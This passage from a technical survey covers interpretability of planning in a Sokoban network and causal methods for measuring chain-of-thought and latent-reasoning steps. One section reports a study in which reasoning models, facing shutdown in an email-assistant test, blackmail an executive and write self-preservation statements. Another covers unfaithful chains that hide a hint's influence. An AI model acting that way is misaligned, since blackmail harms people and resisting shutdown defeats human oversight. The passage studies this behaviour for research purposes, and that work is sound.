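Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, re-examined the network from the 2024 study and found that they could read much of the plan without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels and labelled 59 as *path channels*. A typical path channel marks the squares from which a box will move in a particular direction. Short-term channels mainly cover the next ten moves, and long-term channels cover moves from about 10 to 50 ahead.

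The network needs both short-term and long-term channels when two boxes have to cross the same square. Suppose the first box will move right from that square and the second will later move down. A short-term channel holds "right", and a long-term channel holds "down". While "right" is active, it suppresses the short-term channel for "down". After the agent makes the first push, the suppression ends, and the long-term channel passes "down" to the short-term one.

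Taufeeque and colleagues tested the labels by erasing what a group of channels had stored from earlier moves, while letting the channels recompute their values from a single observation. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, since erasing the stored values of 37 randomly selected path channels reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

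### Extending a route from both ends

The network builds a route in overlapping stages. First, kernels that take the board as input activate path channels next to boxes and targets. Other kernels then extend these short pieces of route, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet. If "right" is active at one square, a forward kernel activates it at the square to its right, and a backward kernel activates it at the square to its left. Weaker kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn. Because the kernels for going straight are stronger, a route tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.

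Walls produce negative values in the path channels. The same kernels spread these values back along a route that has hit a wall, which weakens the route and lets an alternative grow from an earlier branch. In one level, the researchers made the negative values at a wall positive, and the network planned a route through it. They repeated the test on cases from 512 levels where a planned step had suddenly lost more than half its strength next to a negative value. The change prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The rate may be lower for short-term channels because their negative values also arise when directions compete.

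The network chooses between routes through competition. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another, so a small initial advantage grows until one direction remains. In a level with two equally good routes, ablating the kernels connecting the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active. This clearly demonstrates the mechanism, but only in one level.

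A route's growth also depends on how much of the activation each extension preserves. Suppose each new square has 0.8 times the activation of the last. After 20 squares, about 1% of the original activation is left. Multiplying the kernels by 1.2 raises the factor to 0.96, which leaves 44%. Multiplying them by 1.4 raises it to 1.12, which makes the activation almost ten times its starting value.

The real network behaved in a broadly similar way on boards larger than the 10 × 10 used in training. Its plans faded over long distances. Strengthening the state-update kernels by a factor of 1.2 let it solve one type of zigzag level up to 25 × 25 squares instead of 15 × 15. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on one 40 × 40 level got stuck in a loop and the activations elsewhere became chaotic.

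The account of the kernels relies on clean patterns that appear when the researchers average over many kernels. Most individual kernels are shifted or include extra squares. Four more networks trained from different random seeds showed similar averaged extension patterns, and most of the networks also showed the competition between directions. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

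The two studies by Taufeeque's group differ on whether the network compares plans. In 2024, the researchers tentatively concluded that it doesn't perform an explicit search, partly because they found no number that represented the value of each plan. The later study found a different form of comparison, in which the network represents competing routes at the same time and the strength of their activations determines which survives.

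### Stable meanings and changing effects

A path channel means much the same at every tick, so researchers can use one label for all ticks. A high value in a "box right" channel marks a planned push to the right, even if the plan changes two ticks later. Bush and colleagues relied on this stability when they trained probes on the last tick of each move and applied them to every tick. Averaging a channel's values across ticks is riskier, because a route that the network represented briefly and then dropped would look like a weak plan.

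Some channels change their meaning within a move. One channel in the third layer helps to mark the agent's square at the first tick, but at the last tick it signals across the whole board that the next move is "left". Averaging over moves at a fixed tick keeps the two signals separate, while averaging over the three ticks would mix them.

Causal effects are harder to pool, even when a channel's meaning is stable. In the 2025 study, edits to the channels that encode the next move changed the agent's action in 99.7% of 10,000 test cases. These channels feed almost directly into the output, so the result shows where the network reads out its decision rather than where it makes the plan. Edits to the channels for the agent's own route succeeded in 53.2% of cases. Taufeeque and colleagues say this is because these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, so the figure averages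 over two situations. A long-term channel could have no effect on the next move and still determine one 20 moves later.

As in text diffusion models, the layer where a plan is easiest to read isn't always the best to edit. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC with nine layers and one tick per move. The planned box pushes were slightly easier to read in layer 8 than in layer 6, but edits to a box's route succeeded much more often in layer 6.

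Timing can decide which of two valid routes the network chooses. Taufeeque and colleagues placed two unfinished routes in the starting state, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both were two squares short of the target, the network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter. It normally prefers short routes because they connect first, so the effect of adding one square to a plan depends on how far the competing plan has progressed by then. Single-step interventions at each tick would measure this dependence.

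### How far the case extends

Sokoban suits this kind of analysis unusually well. The network's state has a fixed place for every square, and a kernel that connects neighbouring squares can directly represent the result of a push. A language model has no such built-in layout for most of the problems it solves. Taufeeque and colleagues caution that other architectures or games may lead to different algorithms. They also can't explain how this network switches between boxes, or why small, seemingly irrelevant changes to a level sometimes change its plan. 21 of its channels have no clear label.

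Recurrence isn't necessary for a readable plan. In the 2024 study, a probe on an ordinary convolutional network with 3.07 million parameters predicted box directions almost as well as one on the DRC (F1 of 84.5% against 86.4%, though on different sets of levels). That network has no memory, so it recomputes the plan from scratch before each move, and the plan improves only from layer to layer. Bush and colleagues found that edits to the first layer of their own non-recurrent network worked very well, although the plan was easier to read in later layers.

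The tests that add thinking steps or erase stored values should carry over to larger models more readily than the particular kernels. Both tests can be run without a grid, but they require a model whose repeated computation researchers can pause or extend.

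## Chains of reasoning: sentences and hidden vectors as steps

When a model reasons in writing, the text so far is all it carries from one step to the next, so researchers can easily pause the model after any sentence, change the text and let it continue. They can also read each step without a probe or a lens, although a readable sentence may have no effect on the answer.

Because the model samples each token, a sentence's effect is a change in the probabilities of the possible answers. Later sentences can also correct an earlier mistake, such as a wrong sum, or restate a fact that a researcher deleted. A sentence can affect the answer because the model uses its content in later text, or because it leads the model to write something it otherwise wouldn't have.

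Randomness also helps with causal tests. The next sentence depends only on the text so far and the random draws. Sampling many next sentences from the same point therefore works like a randomised experiment, because nothing hidden can influence both the choice of sentence and the rest of the answer.

### A fact stated twice

Suppose a model has to find the total length of a cube's edges, each 5 cm long, and writes:

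1. A cube has 12 edges.
2. There are 12 edges of 5 cm each, so I need to multiply.
3. The total is 60 cm.

The table gives invented probabilities that the model writes "60" in sentence 3 after different versions of the earlier text.

| Text before sentence 3 | Probability of "60" |
|---|---|
| Sentences 1 and 2 | 0.98 |
| Sentence 2 only | 0.98 |
| Sentence 1 only | 0.98 |
| Neither | 0.60 |

Sentences 1 and 2 are redundant in the same way as the firings in the redundancy model. Deleting either one alone has no effect because the other still gives the number of edges. If both are deleted, the model sometimes takes a cube to have 8 edges.

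If we remove sentence 1 and let the model rewrite everything after it, the model has to recall the number of edges by itself, and it reaches the right answer in 60% of runs instead of 98%. The total effect of sentence 1 is therefore 38 percentage points, while its direct effect, with sentence 2 held fixed, is zero.

### Three measures of a sentence's importance

*Thought Anchors* compared three measures on the same transcripts. The transcripts were one correct and one incorrect chain for each of ten competition mathematics questions that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved in 25% to 75% of attempts. The chains averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. A language model sorted the sentences into eight categories, such as planning, computation, recall of facts, and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking.

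The first measure uses resampling. For each sentence $S_i$, the researchers generated 100 continuations from just before it and 100 from just after it. From the first group, they kept only those whose new sentence $T_i$ differed in meaning from $S_i$, as judged by the similarity of the two sentences' embeddings. The *counterfactual importance* of $S_i$ is then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

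where $A'$ is the final answer without the sentence and $A$ the answer with it. Since the model rewrites all the later text, this estimates a total effect. KL divergence is never negative, so the score doesn't show whether the sentence helped or harmed. The same continuations also show how much a sentence raises or lowers the chance that a particular later sentence appears.

For the attention measure, the researchers averaged each head's attention between every pair of sentences and recorded how much each sentence received from sentences at least four positions later. Some heads, which they call *receiver heads*, concentrate on a few sentences. The 16 most concentrated heads tended to attend most to the same sentences (average correlation 0.60), but randomly chosen heads also did this to a lesser extent (0.45). The measure involves no intervention, so it doesn't estimate a direct or total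 effect. A sentence's position in the chain also affects its score.

The masking measure blocks all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every layer and head, and records how much the token probabilities change in each later sentence. Because the text stays the same, this comes closer to measuring a direct effect. Some indirect influence remains, since masking also alters the activations at intermediate sentences, which later tokens attend to. During training, the model also never encountered a sentence it couldn't attend to.

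Masking and resampling agreed only modestly about which sentences affect which others, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The researchers consider this substantial because the two measures capture partly different effects and one measure is noisy. The correlation is too low for one measure to replace the other.

### Why plans can matter more than calculations

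*Thought Anchors* also tested an older method, *forced answering*, which stops the model after each sentence, makes it answer immediately, and compares the answers before and after that sentence. Computations were the most important category on this measure, while planning and uncertainty ranked higher on counterfactual importance.

In one example, a model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five base-16 digits correspond to 20 binary digits, which overlooks a leading zero. In sentence 13, it decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, which eventually led to the correct answer of 19. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence. Forced answering did not show this rise because the model had planned the calculation but hadn't yet done it.

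A calculation can change the answer the model would give if stopped at that point, but an earlier plan may already have made that calculation almost inevitable. If a researcher removes one line of arithmetic, the model can write an equivalent line, whereas removing the plan may change the whole chain. This is consistent with the behavior of the receiver heads, which attended most to planning, uncertainty and checking, and very little to computation.

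The filter for meaning makes it harder to measure the effect of sentences the model almost always writes. If 95 of 100 continuations begin with the same calculation, only five remain for the comparison, and those five may be unusual in other ways.

### How many continuations are enough

Suppose a sentence raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 70%. A researcher who generates one continuation with the sentence and one without will see an improvement in 35% of such comparisons, harm in 15% and no difference in half. With $n$ continuations on each side, the standard error of the estimated difference is

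$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{n}}$$

which is 0.30 for $n = 5$ and 0.07 for $n = 100$. The true difference of 0.20 is smaller than the noise in the first case and about three times as large in the second. And if none of 144 sentences had any effect, about seven would still pass a 5% significance test.

*Thought Branches* argues that a single transcript or a few seeds can't support causal claims about reasoning. A single transcript also doesn't show what the model would have written in place of a given sentence.

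Resampling takes a lot of computation. Generating 100 continuations at each of 144 positions takes 14,400 runs, or about 30 million tokens for one transcript if the average continuation is half as long as the full chain. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, consider thorough resampling too compute-intensive for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

Researchers can also spread the runs over many transcripts. In an experiment on job applications, *Thought Branches* generated 500 chains for each version of a résumé and one continuation from each sentence. It then grouped the sentences by meaning instead of position and averaged their effects on the decision to interview the candidate. Sentences calling the candidate overqualified, for instance, strongly favoured rejection. This design can estimate the effect of a kind of sentence, but not the effect of one sentence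 in one chain.

### Ideas that come back

*Thought Branches* also studied a test scenario in which a model acts as a company's email assistant. The model learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The researchers collected 20 transcripts ending in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 continuations per sentence.

Removing a sentence once may have little effect, because the model can express the same idea later. The researchers therefore resample from the sentence and look for a later one that closely resembles it. If they find one, they resample again from there. In medical terms this is a dynamic regime, since each intervention depends on what the model has just written. A sentence's *resilience* is the number of rounds its content survives. The researchers then recalculate the sentence's importance using only continuations in which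 its content never returns.

Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. They also affected the final decision very little, with a KL divergence of roughly 0.001 to 0.003. Plans influenced it more. Without the correction for returning content, all categories looked about equally important.

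The researchers suggest that the self-preservation statements rationalise a decision instead of causing it. This result concerns only the sentences, so self-preservation could still influence the model in other ways. The prompt still describes the planned shutdown after the sentence is removed, just as sentence 2 in the cube example still supplies the number of edges. The researchers don't treat their finding as definitive, because their method can't detect a motive that the model represents internally but doesn't write down.

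### Inserted sentences and hidden hints

Researchers often test a chain of reasoning by inserting a new sentence into it. *Thought Branches* compared handwritten sentences and sentences from other transcripts with sentences sampled from the model at the same point. The inserted sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Handwritten sentences and those from other transcripts had average effects near zero on blackmail. The sampled sentences had larger effects and for some targets eliminated blackmail. The model ignored 11% of the sampled sentences, compared with 24% to 28% of the others.

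An edit that the model would be unlikely to write can therefore make the model's reasoning look less important than it is. However, part of the gap may come from content, because a sentence the model writes for a specific situation can be more relevant than a stock phrase such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this".

Another experiment used multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer. The researchers chose 40 chains in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first $i$ sentences of each chain into a prompt without the hint and generated 100 continuations. This resembles activation patching, with text in place of activations. The share of hinted answers usually grew gradually as they copied more sentences. No single sentence accounted for most of the hint's influence, so ranking sentences by their individual effects could miss influence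 spread across the chain.

### Scoring one transcript without resampling

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, propose a cheaper method called AttriCoT. They argue that a user who sees one particular transcript may want an explanation of that transcript instead of the distribution it came from. The method divides the prompt into units $x_s$ and the output into units $y_t$, such as sentences. It deletes one unit at a time, keeps the rest of the text, and measures how probable each later unit still is. It then fits a linear *structural causal model*, a set of equations that describe how each unit depends on earlier ones:

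$$\log P(y_t) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_s \alpha_{s,t}\, I(x_s) + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\, I(y_\tau)$$

Here $I$ is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if it is missing, and the log-probability is an average over the unit's tokens. The coefficient $\beta_{\tau,t}$ is the score for unit $\tau$'s influence on unit $t$. In the default version, which deletes one unit at a time, the score is the drop in log-probability when unit $\tau$ is missing, unless the researchers add an optional penalty that shrinks the scores.

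Such scores are close to direct effects, and they miss redundancy. In the cube example, sentences 1 and 2 each get a score of 0 for influence on "60". In a run that omits both sentences, the log-probability of "60" falls by $\ln(0.98/0.60) \approx 0.49$. When the fit includes this run, each sentence gets a score of about 0.25.

Wei and colleagues tested a version that also deletes random pairs of units, with as many pairs as there are units. With 144 units there are 10,296 possible pairs, so any particular pair has only a 1.4% chance of being tested. This version did slightly better than the default in most of their tests.

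The default needs one forward pass per unit. For a chain of 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens, this means processing about 600,000 tokens, a fiftieth of the estimate for resampling. The actual difference is larger because a model can process existing text in parallel but has to generate new text one token at a time.

Wei and colleagues evaluated the scores by deleting the earlier units that a method ranked highest and measuring how much less probable a later unit became. On school mathematics problems, AttriCoT did 3% to 19% better than the stronger version of *Thought Anchors*' masking method across four models. However, the comparison favours AttriCoT because the test measures the same quantity that AttriCoT estimates, while masking measures any change in the token probabilities.

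AttriCoT can detect some of a plan's influence, because the calculation that follows becomes less probable when the plan is deleted. It can't show what the model would have written instead, or whether that text would have led to the same answer. It is hard to study how a model makes a particular kind of decision without resampling, which takes much more compute than deletion. But deletion may be enough to find which earlier sentences support a line in a given transcript.

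### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used forced answering to look for the point where a model settles on its answer. They studied three models on mathematics, logic and science questions, and kept only chains in which reasoning clearly improved the answer. They defined the *commitment boundary* as the sentence that produces the largest rise in confidence. In gpt-oss-20b, this rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. The boundary came after 43% to 68% of the chain's tokens in that model, depending on the dataset, but after only 13% to 23% in Gemma 4.

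The researchers also changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on hard mathematics problems. They either changed numbers before the boundary and cut off the text after it, or kept the whole chain and changed numbers only after the boundary.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer unchanged, edits up to the boundary | Answer unchanged, edits after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

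Scalena and colleagues conclude that text after the boundary has little or no influence. The table supports a weaker claim, since heavy edits to this text still changed 28% of the answers. The two conditions also differ in more than the location of the edits, because the original calculation remained available when the edits came after the boundary, while no later text could repair the damage when they came before it.

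Forced answering also shows only the answer the model would give if it had to stop. The answer is settled only if the model would rarely reach a different one by continuing. *Thought Anchors* applied this stricter criterion and treated a chain as settled once more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. On average, though, the rest of a chain seems to add little. Scalena and colleagues used a probe to detect the boundary and stopped the reasoning there, which saved up to 55% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy.

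Boppana and colleagues found that a model's final answer could be predicted much earlier on easy questions than on hard ones. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and compared three ways of predicting the answer: forced answers, probes, and a language model that read the reasoning so far. On the easier, general-knowledge questions, the probes could predict the final answer almost from the start, long before the language model reading the reasoning could. On the harder, graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Stopping the reasoning early saved up to 80% of the tokens on the easier questions and up to 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy.

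Scalena and colleagues report that the model family matters more than difficulty. The disagreement may arise partly because they excluded questions that a model could answer without reasoning, which are the questions where its answer is most likely to be settled from the start.

Pooling also helped the probes. A linear probe on a single token's activations performed near chance, while one that learned which earlier tokens to combine worked well. Boppana and colleagues explain that no single token is likely to encode the answer consistently throughout a long chain. A plain average would give every token the same weight, including the many that carry no information about the answer.

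Models may make some decisions before they start reasoning. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studies models' decisions about whether to call an external tool. A linear probe could sometimes predict the choice before the model had written any reasoning. Steering along the corresponding direction reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often wrote reasoning that justified the new choice.

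An agent's full run is harder to study this way because the state carried from step to step includes files, web pages and other things that the agent changes. To resample from the middle of the run, researchers would have to restore all of these as well as the text.

### Hidden vectors in place of sentences

Some models feed hidden vectors back in as input where a reasoning model would write text. Coconut and CODI, the two most studied designs, usually produce six vectors between the question and the answer. Both learn from written solutions. Coconut's training gradually replaces written steps with vectors, while CODI learns to match the internal state that written reasoning produces just before the answer. Because nobody can read the vectors directly, they add to the opaque serial depth of the computation.

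The hidden vectors don't always affect the answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, ended the hidden reasoning early and checked whether the answer changed. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no vectors. Models with written reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their steps to reach their final answer.

On school mathematics problems, the hidden reasoning did affect the answers. But when Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could each answer with or without hidden reasoning, using it clearly improved accuracy in only one of four cases, by 5.9 percentage points. So an existing model can depend on its hidden vectors even where training it to answer directly would have worked about as well.

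They then applied the logit lens to each vector and searched the ten highest-scoring words for the steps of a known solution. When they also counted numbers from the question, they found a complete solution for 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems and 24% to 36% of incorrectly answered ones. Solutions to unrelated problems appeared in at most 8% of cases. They point out that this evidence is correlational, because a model may represent a correct solution without using it.

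In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) used patching to test for causal effects. They trained a three-layer version of CODI on the multiply-and-add-1 task modulo 50, which was also used in the MR-Loop experiments. A two-step problem has three input numbers and one intermediate result. Using the logit lens, Liang and Pan could decode that result from all six vectors, with average probabilities between 0.36 and 0.71.

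The researchers then changed the second number and restored the original activations at one position at a time. Restoring them recovered up to 100% of the correct answers at the marker just before the first vector, about 80% at the first vector, and about 70% at the second vector in the earlier layers. It recovered none at the later vectors, although the intermediate result was still readable there.

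The third and fourth vectors can also supply the result. When Liang and Pan blocked the answer position from reading any of the vectors or the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8%, but leaving any one of the first four vectors readable restored most of it. Patching only the third or fourth vector, however, leaves the wrong result in the vectors before it. An early patch avoids this conflict because the model recomputes everything that follows.

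The model apparently copies the final input number directly from the question and combines it with the intermediate result at the end. Restoring this number at any of the six vectors recovered no answers, while restoring it at the answer position in a late layer recovered all of them.

The step-by-step pattern held for two and three steps. With four or more, usually only the last one or two intermediate results were readable. Liang and Pan attribute this to lost information, since different earlier results can lead to the same later one, as with MR-Loop. Only 20 of the 49 possible inputs avoid this loss, and the chance that four in a row avoid it is $(20/49)^4$, or about 3%, so a model can often manage with a partial record of earlier results. When the task used remainders after division by a prime number, where no information is lost, accuracy dropped sharply and even the last intermediate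 result was no longer readable.

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) replaced one vector at a time with zeros in larger versions of both designs. On school mathematics problems, this changed 10% to 20% or more of the answers in several models, and in some of them the middle steps mattered most. On common-sense questions, it mostly changed less than 10% of the answers. As with other ablations, some answers could have changed because zeroing a vector disrupted the model generally, and a low rate could mean that other vectors carried the same information.

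Li and colleagues also measured how changing one step affects later ones. In written reasoning, the strongest effects were mostly on the next step, while in the hidden chains they often skipped several steps. The comparison may exaggerate the difference because, for written reasoning, the researchers changed the last layer's state at the end of a sentence. In an ordinary transformer, later positions don't receive that state as input, so it can affect them only through the next token. In Coconut and CODI, the last layer's state becomes part of the input to everything that follows.

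Other studies of hidden reasoning give different accounts of what each step does. *Scratchpad Thinking* reports that in CODI, even-numbered steps store numbers and odd-numbered steps calculate with them. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* finds that early vectors have the most causal influence. Both accounts can be true, since a step's influence also depends on its position in the sequence. If CODI does alternate between storage and calculation, an average over its six vectors would combine both kinds of step.
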